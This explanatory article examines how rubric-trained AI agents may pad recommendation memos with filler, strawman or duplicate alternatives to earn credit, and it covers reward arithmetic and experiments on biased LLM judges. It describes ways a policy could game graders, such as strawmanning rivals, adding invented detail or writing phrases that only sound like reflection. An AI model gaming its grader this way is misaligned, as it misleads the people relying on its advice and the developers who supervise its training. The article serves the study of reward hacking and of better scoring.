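# How AI agents pad lists of alternatives to satisfy a grading criterion, and how to score alternatives instead

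## What an alternatives criterion asks for, and how a list can meet it on paper

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and choosing what to do next. Developers train and test agents on work that ends in a recommendation, such as which experiment to run or what price to offer for a company. This work rarely has an answer key, so developers often grade the agent's report against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A rubric may include an alternatives criterion, which gives credit for considering courses of action other than the one the agent recommends.

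An alternatives criterion is meant to encourage comparison, because someone who has compared several ways of doing a thing is less likely to have missed a better one. But the grader, whether a person or another model, sees a written list, and an agent can write one without comparing anything. It can name options that nobody competent would choose (filler options), describe a good option so unfairly that rejecting it looks obvious (a strawman option), or enter one option three times in different words. These are all forms of padding when they serve to raise a score. No known experiment has trained an agent on an alternatives criterion and then measured the padding, so the evidence comes from similar cases, some more applicable than others.

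### Judging a decision apart from its result

Decision analysis, a discipline that grew out of work by Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford in the 1960s, rejects grading decisions by how they turn out. People who choose under uncertainty control the choice but not the luck that follows. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) gives the example of driving home after too many drinks, which is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely.

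Judges find it hard to set aside how a decision turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would raise a man's life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of the people who have it. Although the students had all the relevant information the physician had, they gave the decision a mean rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger gap, with ratings of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure.

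Baron and Hershey allow that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge knows little of what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive the judge about it. This exception matters for agents because grading the process takes luck out of the score but makes the grader rely on an account written by the agent being graded.

Long tasks give another reason to look past the final result. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result alone does not show which choices were sound, because a failed run can go wrong at any of several choices or in the execution. The paper adds that when a choice sits inside generated text, someone must identify the alternatives before judging it. Its benchmark avoids this problem by fixing the options in advance. For instance, a question about a research agent's next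 action comes with four candidates drawn from a vocabulary of ten. Fixed options also prevent the agent from padding the list, which it can do when it writes a recommendation from scratch and supplies the options itself.

Some developers already reward process in training. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, adds a score for disciplined work on software bugs, such as writing tests that reproduce the fault, because a reward for the final result leaves that behaviour unsupervised. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process rewards give denser feedback than outcome rewards, but are harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified.

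### What makes an alternative good

Decision analysis offers the fullest statement of what an alternatives criterion should reward, in a standard called decision quality. The standard has six requirements: an appropriate frame (what the problem is and what it includes), creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and tradeoffs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. According to *The Requirements for Decision Quality*, a chapter of the book by Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, alternatives define what we can do, information is what we know, values are what we want, and reasoning combines the three into a choice.

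Spetzler and colleagues define an alternative as a possible course of action and say that a decision needs at least two. (They count the eventual choice as an alternative, whereas an alternatives criterion concerns the others.) They set seven tests, five for each alternative and two for the set. Each alternative should be creative, meaning not immediately obvious; feasible, meaning the decision maker could carry it out; and compelling, meaning it has enough potential value to interest people. It should differ from the others in ways that matter, which rules out minor variations. It should also be a reasonable contender and not a "decoy", their word for a patently inferior option added to make another look good. The set should cover a broad range of choices and stay manageable in number. Four options are likely to be better than three, but 20 are not better than four, because somebody has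 to analyse and compare every one. The McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas, which teaches the framework, makes the same point using 15 options instead of 20.

Even the shortest versions of the standard include some condition on quality. *Decision Maker's Rights for Achieving DQ* (2016), a single page from Spetzler's consulting firm, Strategic Decisions Group, calls for "viable and distinct choices". Alexis and Spetzler, in *What is Decision-Making?*, ask for "real choices". A rubric line that reads only "considers alternatives" omits the adjectives that set this condition.

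The tests can conflict. Spetzler and colleagues describe a corporate team that held back a strategy it thought too crazy for its conservative leaders. The leaders took it up, and analysis gave it four times the potential value of any other strategy on the list. A grader who marks down every odd alternative would have marked down this one. In a second story, an oil company's engineers kept proposing a remote site that would both extract bitumen, a heavy form of oil, and refine it. Their board insisted on more modest alternatives, and the analysis favoured extracting the bitumen and leaving the refining to others. Both stories illustrate the standard that a real alternative must be capable of winning, but they don't test it, since they come from consultants who sell the method.

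The oil engineers had fallen into what Spetzler and colleagues call the advocacy trap. Advocates want approval, and a feasible alternative weakens their case, so they have no reason to offer one. An agent scored on how convincing its recommendation looks is in much the same position. An alternatives criterion gives it a reason to list alternatives, but no reason to include one that might beat its recommendation.

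Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) has decision makers rate each of the six requirements for a good decision from 0 to 100% before they act. A rating of 100% means that further improvement would not be worth the effort. For a small, reversible decision, a recommendation and one good rival may already rate 100% on alternatives. A memo with six options may fall well short if none of the extra ones could have changed the choice. The lowest of the six ratings sets the quality of the whole decision, so a long list cannot make up for poor reasoning, as it can under most rubrics used in training, which add points together.

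### How a rubric becomes a training reward

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a rubric as a structured set of criteria for judging performance along several dimensions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such rubrics as a training signal for questions in medicine and science.

The model in training, called the policy, receives a question and writes 16 separate answers. A second language model acts as grader. In the most explicit version of the method it checks each answer against each criterion and returns a yes or a no. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

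$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria per question and weighted essential items 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They phrased pitfalls as errors the answer avoids and weighted them 0.9. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional item, an answer that meets only the essential and optional items scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

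A training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the policy so that answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which builds on this method, points out that all the text the policy wrote in one attempt receives the same adjustment. If a memo scores well because of one excellent paragraph, the update also makes the rest of the memo more likely, including five pointless options.

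The method improves models. The best version in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than a method in which the grader rates each answer from 1 to 10. A version that applied the same generic criteria to every question did worse, they think because such criteria miss what each question requires. "Considers alternatives" is also a generic criterion if nothing more specific is added.

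There is also a gap between passing a rubric and meeting the aim it approximates, and no choice of weights closes it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the grader applies it, not to meet that aim. A policy is reward hacking when it raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

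### Grading the path: DeepFinance

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. It grades an agent's process as well as its final numbers, because two analysts can produce identical figures while one of them relies on completely wrong assumptions.

Each DeepFinance task has an average of 84 expert-written criteria, divided into three categories. Output criteria cover the results. In a task about buying a company called Corliss, one of these requires a reconciled revenue of $42.880 million. Workflow criteria cover whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence, for instance by showing a line-by-line bridge from booked to reconciled revenue with the record behind each line. Judgment criteria cover whether the evidence supports the agent's assumptions and decisions.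 One of these requires the workbook to recommend an all-cash offer with no later payment. The score is the percentage of criteria met, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, reached 57.6%. DeepFinance tests agents but doesn't train them, so it cannot show what they would learn to do if this score were their reward.

An alternatives criterion would belong under workflow or judgment, but the published sample of the Corliss rubric contains none. Its criteria name particular facts and choices. Alternatives still matter a good deal in these tasks. In one acquisition, the buyer could choose the closing date, and moving it lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Several attempts by the frontier models noted that the buyer could choose the date, but none found the saving, and adding five invented deal structures in an appendix would not have helped.

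### Three memos about a database

A smaller case makes the forms of padding easier to see. Suppose an agent must recommend how to move a retailer's 12-terabyte order database to a new cloud cluster before its current data centre closes in three months. The retailer can stop taking orders for ten minutes at most and must not lose any.

| Option | What it involves | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate and switch | Copy the data to the new cluster while the shop stays open. Stream every later change across until the two match. Then stop orders for a few minutes, check the records and point the application at the new cluster. | The recommendation |
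| Dual writing | For some weeks the application writes every order to both databases. Engineers copy the older records across, compare the two databases and move the reading of data over in stages. | Serious rival: almost no downtime and an easy way back, but it needs new application code, and the two copies may drift apart |
| Day-long copy | Close the shop, export everything, load it into the new cluster and reopen. | Filler: about a day of downtime |
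| Retyping | Hire temporary staff to enter the records by hand. | Filler: hopeless at this size |
| Staying put | Leave the database in the present data centre. | Filler: the building closes |
| Faster reports | Rewrite the slowest sales reports. | Filler: moves nothing |
| Smaller backups | Compress the old backup files. | Filler: moves nothing |

All three memos recommend replicating and switching. Memo A lists dual writing as its only alternative. Memo B lists only the five fillers. Memo C lists dual writing and the five fillers.

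If the criterion requires only that alternatives appear, all three memos pass. If it scores the number of alternatives, C ranks first with six, B second with five and A last with one. Under the decision-quality tests, A ranks first because it offers a real choice, though Spetzler and colleagues consider two options seldom sufficient and might ask its author for another. C ranks second because it offers the same choice but the reader has to search for it, and B ranks last because it offers no choice.

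### Four forms of padding

Faster reports and smaller backups are irrelevant options. They look reasonable on a list because either might be worth doing, but the retailer could do both and still need to move its database. A quick check is to ask whether choosing the option would make the recommendation unnecessary.

Infeasible options answer the question, but nobody could carry them out within the limits of the case. The day-long copy, retyping and staying put all fail in this way. Feasibility depends on the facts of the case. For a firm that shuts every weekend, the day-long copy would be a serious alternative, perhaps the best one, so a grader who does not know about the ten-minute limit cannot tell that it is infeasible here. A memo can also have a good reason to mention an infeasible option. A manager may well ask why the shop cannot close for a day, and one sentence can answer that.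 The option becomes padding when it earns credit as a real alternative to the recommendation.

Memo B could also have reached a high count by wording one plan three ways: "stream the changes across and cut over", "keep the new cluster in step and switch at a quiet hour", and "synchronise the two, then redirect the application". Two entries are separate alternatives if the difference between them matters to the choice. Similar wording is a poor guide to this, since a plan that differs only in its date can be a separate alternative if the date changes the result, as with the $1.25 million in DeepFinance.

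A strawman is harder to catch than filler and does more damage. Suppose a memo describes dual writing as "permanently rewriting the application to maintain two databases, with no means of checking that they agree", when the real proposal lasts some weeks and includes that check. A grader has to know the fair version, or work it out, to see that the description is unfair. A reader can skip the line about backups, but someone who reads the distorted account of dual writing may believe that the memo examined the main alternative and found good reasons to reject it.

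An agent can learn to pad its lists without intending to deceive anyone. Among 16 memos on the same question, some will happen to have longer lists than others. If the grader gives those memos more credit, they score above the group's average, and the training update makes long lists a little more likely in the next 16 memos. After enough rounds, the policy pads habitually. An agent might also pad on purpose, and its memo could read exactly the same.

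## Why padding pays under common scoring rules

We can show with arithmetic, without training a model, that some scoring rules favour padding. Consider three rules for scoring the database memos. A capped count gives a fifth of a point for each alternative, up to five. A threshold criterion is met if the memo considers at least three alternatives. An additive rubric adds that result to those of nine other criteria of equal weight. To isolate the effect of the lists, suppose every memo meets seven of the other nine criteria.

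| Scoring rule | Memo A (dual writing only) | Memo B (five fillers) | Memo C (dual writing and five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped count | 1/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Threshold of three | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive rubric of ten | 7/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |

Memo A loses in every row because it lists only the one option worth comparing. Memos B and C tie in every row, so dual writing adds nothing to the score once the fillers are there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, quite different behaviours get the same score, and training pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce.

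The additive rubric gives the list at most one point in ten, but that point can offset a fault elsewhere. Suppose memo A estimates the downtime of its plan correctly, while a fourth memo gets the estimate wrong and adds the five fillers. If they match on everything else, both score 7/10, even though the fourth memo could lead the retailer to close its shop for far longer than ten minutes.

### The fixed-price argument

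*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to curb reward hacking, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which argues that the adding itself causes trouble, both start from the usual additive reward, the weighted share of criteria met. If *W* is the total weight and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion *j*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{W}\, p_j$$

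Meeting criterion *j* adds *w<sub>j</sub>*/*W* to the score, however hard the criterion is to meet. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns the same as a reminder to stay hydrated, though only the decision takes clinical reasoning. A policy that maximises expected reward gets no extra reward for meeting the harder criterion, so if it cannot meet them all, it will meet the easy ones first.

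Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be for alternatives. Say a filler option takes 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the grader counts it 95% of the time. The agent spends 1,000 tokens thinking of a serious candidate and checking it against the retailer's limits. Only 60% of these searches produce an entry that the grader counts, because an honest agent leaves out candidates that turn out to be infeasible.

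| | Filler option | Search for a serious option |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a counted entry | 95% | 60% |
| Expected reward under the capped count | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Expected reward per 1,000 tokens, below the cap | 3.8 | 0.12 |

Filler scores about 32 times as much for the same effort. It also scores higher under the threshold criterion. If the grader judges each entry independently, four fillers take 200 tokens and have a 98.6% chance of yielding the three counted entries, while five serious searches take 5,000 tokens and have a 68% chance. In the rubric of ten, where the criterion is worth 0.1, the fillers score 0.099 on average and the searches 0.068.

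Padding displaces analysis only when the policy's effort is limited. The formula doesn't penalize tokens, so a policy with unlimited room could carry out the searches and add the fillers too. The fillers would then only waste the reader's time. In practice there is usually a limit, such as the 8,192 tokens allowed per answer in the experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

Giving the alternatives criterion less weight reduces the reward for padding but doesn't eliminate it. If each of the other nine criteria carries three times its weight, passing it still adds 1/28 to the score, and 200 tokens of filler are nearly always enough to pass.

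### Measuring the prices before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this argument on a real rubric by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Adding the name of a concrete item, with no analysis of it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, so an answer could undergo both edits and still score higher. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, which makes the effect of the deletion hardly distinguishable from noise.

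A filler option is much like one of these bare names. However, adding correct, relevant material that no criterion had asked for raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, about three times as much as a bare name. Filler has the advantage because it is easier to produce, and a policy that could produce real content just as easily would do better with that. In science, naming an item did not detectably raise the reward, and 195 of 300 such edits left it unchanged. The science criteria required work, such as deriving a threshold energy, that can't be done by naming an item. "Considers at least three alternatives" is closer to the medical criteria, since a name can satisfy it.

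### When serious work can still win

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in students and employees. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model an agent with a fixed budget of effort and an evaluator who sees only certain features of the result. The evaluator may use any scoring rule in which raising a feature never lowers the score. They prove that if the agent can replace the effort the evaluator wants with a smaller amount of some other effort, without lowering any feature, then no such rule will get any of the wanted effort from an agent who responds optimally.

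If the score depends only on the number of alternatives, 50 tokens of filler can earn an agent the same score as 1,000 tokens of search. No formula that rewards a higher count, whether linear, capped or otherwise, can make the search worthwhile.

The result also has a hopeful side, as their classroom example shows. An hour of study raises a student's test and homework results by 2 units each. An hour of cheating raises only the test result, by 3, and an hour of copying raises only the homework result, by 3. Studying is the less efficient way to raise either result alone, but matching an hour of study on both takes two thirds of an hour of cheating and two thirds of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour in total. A teacher who weights the two results properly can therefore make studying the best choice.

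The same could hold for the memo, because an agent that examines dual writing properly may also learn things that help it meet criteria about lost orders and about reversing the move if it fails. If faking those results as well would take more than the 950 tokens that filler saves, the criteria can be weighted to make the real examination worthwhile. An alternatives criterion is therefore easier to game when it is scored alone than when it is scored with other criteria that draw on the same analysis.

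Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule of this kind can elicit the wanted effort, a weighted sum can too. This seems to conflict with the claim in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that adding scores is the weak point. The conflict probably comes from different assumptions. In the classroom model, features rise smoothly with effort and the teacher can choose weights to suit the student, whereas a training rubric has yes-or-no criteria and weights fixed in advance. The dispute matters less for a criterion that only counts alternatives, because a list of fillers meets it however the developer combines the scores.

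*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into any quality that the evaluation leaves out. The proof builds on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees neglect tasks that are hard to measure. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real goal. The agent treats an unscored quality with true weight *w* as if its weight were (1 − λ)*w*. If λ is 0.8 and the rubric scores only the number of options, the agent gives the seriousness of those options a fifth of its true weight.

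Wang and Huang's theorem proves that a shortfall exists but not how large it is, and a small λ makes it small. Their description of reward hacking as structural, not a bug that developers can correct, therefore suggests more than the theorem proves. They acknowledge that the shortfall shrinks when work on a scored quality also improves an unscored one, as studying does in the classroom. It disappears if the evaluation covers every quality that matters, though they consider that unrealistic for general AI.

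### Why recall alone invites listing

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eat Your Precision* that the usual rubric score measures recall, the share of wanted items that an answer contains, but not precision, the share of the answer's items that are wanted and correct. Redundant or unnecessary material therefore does not lower the score unless a criterion forbids it, and such criteria are uncommon. In RubricHub, a widely used collection of training rubrics, 90.2% of criteria require something to be present and 8.6% require something to be absent, according to a count by Mahmoud and colleagues that Ryu and colleagues cite.

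The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) notes that a search engine can always reach perfect recall by returning every document for every query, and that recall never falls as the engine returns more documents.

A developer could instead have an expert list the serious alternatives and score each memo by its recall, the fraction of that list it contains. Suppose the expert's list for the database has two entries, dual writing and an option that none of the memos mentions. Memos A and C each have a recall of 1/2, and memo B has a recall of 0. This improves on counting because B no longer gains anything from its fillers. But A and C get the same score, even though A's precision (the fraction of its alternatives that are on the expert's list) is 1/1 and C's is 1/6.

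Recall also gives the agent a reason to keep guessing. An entry with a 2% chance of matching the missing option raises expected recall by one percentage point, and no entry can lower it. If recall is the only measure, the best list therefore contains everything the agent can think of, however unlikely. A simple average of recall and precision does not solve this, because a system that returns everything still gets about 50%. Search researchers usually use the F-score, which stays close to the lower of the two.

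### What a cap changes

A cap limits how many entries can earn credit, but it doesn't affect which entries fill those places. With a cap of five, an agent that has found two serious options still gains by adding three fillers. It may also gain by going past five if the grader sometimes fails to count an entry. If the grader counts each entry 95% of the time, as above, a sixth entry adds 0.043 to the expected score and a seventh adds 0.006.

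Lowering the cap to one removes most of the reason to write a long list. All three memos then get full marks, including memo B, which would still get them if retyping were its only alternative. A low cap limits how much a manager has to read, but a serious option still scores no higher than a filler.

School examiners treat surplus answers more harshly. The English exam board AQA tells its science markers that "right + wrong = wrong" when a question requires a set number of answers and the pupil gives more. AQA's *Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019) gives the example of a question that asks for two planets. "Neptune, Mars, Moon" gets one mark out of two, and "Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon" gets none. However, examiners do not penalise neutral answers. The penalty works only if the grader recognises bad options, so if a grader applied this rule to the memos and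 judged "faster reports" to be neutral, the entry would still go unpenalised.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument that padding pays when each criterion earns fixed points is about the objective, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says explicitly that it does not prove what an optimiser will find. Saying that a policy chooses easy criteria is also a figure of speech. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training by policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, need not produce an agent that seeks reward. Padding also has to appear in some samples before training can make it more common.

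Chance and the details of training affect when that happens. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and noted the step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. Models that cheated more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Sampling more attempts per problem made models reach it sooner. Those loopholes involve program tests rather than lists of options, but the finding limits what anyone can predict from incentives alone.

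Language models produce lists readily, so serious options are more likely to be rare than padding is. If a policy padded one memo in 1,000, a group of 16 memos would have only a 1.6% chance of containing a padded one, so training would seldom reinforce padding. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) found that ordinary rubric-based training steadily reduced the variety of a model's answers. If a policy settles on filler early, it may seldom write a better memo that it could learn from. The threshold criterion stops pushing the policy towards longer lists once all 16 memos pass, because they then all get the same score on it.

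With the invented numbers, a length penalty can discourage a serious search while still rewarding filler. Suppose the developer deducts 0.2 for every 1,000 tokens the agent generates. Under the capped count, a filler still adds 0.18 to the score after a deduction of 0.01. A serious search adds only 0.12 before a deduction of 0.2, so the policy scores higher without it. The penalty does remove the incentive to include the seventh filler, which added only 0.006. Penalizing only the length of the final memo would avoid discouraging the search, though a fair description of dual writing will still be longer than a line about backups. In the medical training runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a tighter length limit barely improved the quality of the answers.

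An attentive grader helps more because it makes a filler less likely to count. When tokens are unlimited, a serious search scores higher per attempt than padding if the grader rejects just over 40% of fillers. When tokens are scarce, the grader has to reject more than 97%. The grader also needs a criterion that lets it reject fillers, because "considers at least three alternatives", applied as written, requires it to pass memo B.

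A long list can also be the right answer. *Evaluation in information retrieval* gives the example of paralegals and intelligence analysts, who put up with many irrelevant results because missing a relevant one is worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the ordinary additive reward did slightly better than the paper's own method on ResearchQA, a set of research questions for which breadth is the goal. If the retailer's managers had two years and wanted to know every way they might move the database, a list of 15 options could be worth reading even if a few were long shots. It still shouldn't include options that no one could carry out, such as retyping 12 terabytes by hand.

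## Experiments on how graders respond to length, lists and signs of deliberation

In the invented example above, the grader counted 95% of fillers. Researchers can measure how much various kinds of padding affect real graders. They usually change one surface feature of an answer, such as its length, keep the content the same and check whether the grade changes. This literature calls a model that grades answers a judge. Most of the judges below are general language models that choose the better of two whole answers, and others are reward models, which developers train to give each answer a number. A rubric grader instead returns a yes or a no on each criterion, and none of these experiments used an alternatives criterion.

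### Length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. Each pair contained an ordinary answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score, from −1 to 1, is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Other pairs presented the same content in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose, and a positive score there means the judge preferred markdown.

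| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges tended to reward extra words that added no information. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the short answer just six more times than the long one, which is weak evidence that it prefers short answers and no evidence about other Claude models. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. So some judges reliably detect missing content but not padding. Such a grader might mark down a memo for omitting dual writing but not for including five useless options.

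*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges would choose a longer answer over a better one. The researchers took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then shortened the preferred answer and lengthened the other. They kept the 291 pairs in which a strong model still judged the preferred answer better, and counted how often a judge's correct verdict became wrong after the edit. The rate was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5% for o4-mini and 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was highest, at 73.8%, for Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned specifically for judging.

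These rates overstate how much accuracy the better judges lose, because some verdicts flip whenever the text changes. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 verdicts in 4,504. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times.

A larger and more recent comparison found almost no length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a set of chat questions called MT-Bench, and all of them scored below 0.011 on its measure of this bias. The paper warns against generalising, since it used one rubric and one way of measuring differences in length. The test may also be an easy one, since it detected hardly any bias even in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that had the highest score, 0.010.

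### Lists and shallow breadth

Format influenced four of Soumik's five judges more than length did. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured long answers the least of the five but strongly favoured markdown. Five filler alternatives formatted as neat bullets might therefore score well even with a judge that doesn't favour length itself.

Preferring lists is less clearly a mistake. Soumik's two human annotators preferred the markdown version in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges preferred it in 73% to 97%. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement between models and people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which used 100 questions and three raters for each. Models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people about as often. Options are probably easier to compare in a list than in prose, so a grader doesn't need to guard against preferring lists,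 provided it also assesses their contents.

Models and people disagreed much more about length and vagueness. Reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. The vagueness test is the closest of these edits to padding. A language model rewrote an answer to sound comprehensive by touching briefly on many aspects of the subject, then rewrote the result to go deeply into the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. The judge chose between these two versions, so length could have little effect on its choice.

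On 100 such pairs, mostly about research on language technology, the reward models chose the shallow version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. One question was about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The shallow answer had eight headings, including "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little under any of them. People preferred the answer that discussed particular methods, but the model scored the shallow one higher. General language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than people did. However, the human raters had written the paper and knew what they were looking for.

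The shallow answer resembles memo B, which lists five names without analysis, and the deep one resembles memo A, which examines a single rival. But every heading in the shallow answer was relevant to the question. A judge might more easily see that faster sales reports are irrelevant to moving a database than that a relevant point lacks depth.

An agent could also make a filler look credible with invented detail, such as a precise cost for retyping the records. Zhou and colleagues tested something similar by adding specific figures and technical terms to the worse answer. This reversed only 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 1.4% of the correct verdicts from Kimi K2, a large general model, but 75.1% of Auto-J-13B's. Strong general judges seem much less susceptible to false precision than to length.

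### Signs of deliberation

Developers add an alternatives criterion to get the agent to deliberate, but some judges respond to words that only sound like deliberation. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that DeepSeek models tended to favour whichever answer came last. On one set of preference pairs, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer 93% of the time when it came second and 39% when it came first. The researchers suspected that the models treated the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion, because they were trained on data that often contains long reasoning followed by a final answer.

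To test this, they inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek judges then favoured the later answer more strongly, which they called superficial reflection bias. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on 500 pairs, always putting the better answer first. The phrase turned correct verdicts into wrong ones at rates from 7.1% for Qwen3-8B to 33.7% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. For o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were between 8% and 12%, and some of those flips would probably have happened after any change to the prompt.

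In both experiments the phrase stood between two rival answers, where it made the second look like a correction of the first. An agent writing a memo controls only its own text, but it could still write "we first considered retyping the records, but on reflection...". A memo that dismisses several filler alternatives before reaching its recommendation also presents false starts followed by a conclusion. It is reasonable to guess that a judge would give credit for this structure, but neither experiment tested it.

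### What judges leave out of their explanations

Judges' explanations may not reveal these biases. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between two answers and briefly explain the choice. They falsely labelled one answer as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any explanation, and they instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

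A follow-up with six judges, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), found some exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but swapping the labels still moved their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points. When they judged short stories, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories moved by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates.

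Date labels are not padding, and a judge limited to a sentence or two will leave things out. Still, a judge swayed by the length of a list could write that the memo "considers a thorough range of alternatives", which would give a developer no reason to suspect that length affected the grade. Removing the fillers and grading the memo again is a better check than reading the judge's explanation.

### Ratings of actual alternatives

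The experiments described so far tested answers in general. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an alternatives criterion, because its evaluators rated alternatives. The researchers collected 307 moral dilemmas with two options each. They added to each a compromise between those options and a "reframed" alternative that changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone whose interests the original options ignored.

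In one part of the study, evaluators compared alternatives written by people and by three language models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each source won, overall and on feasibility alone.

| Source | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 43.8 |
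| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 33.8 |

The most preferred alternatives were not always the most feasible. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 67.7% of comparisons overall and the human ones 23.7%, but the two were nearly tied on feasibility. Two experts who scored alternatives against a checklist saw a similar pattern. They gave GPT-5 90.0 out of 100 and people 60.0 for changing the frame of the dilemma, but 79.5 and 76.0 for realism within the scenario. An overall rating can therefore miss a weakness that a separate question about feasibility would reveal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reframed alternatives, however, did well on both measures, ranking first on feasibility and second overall.

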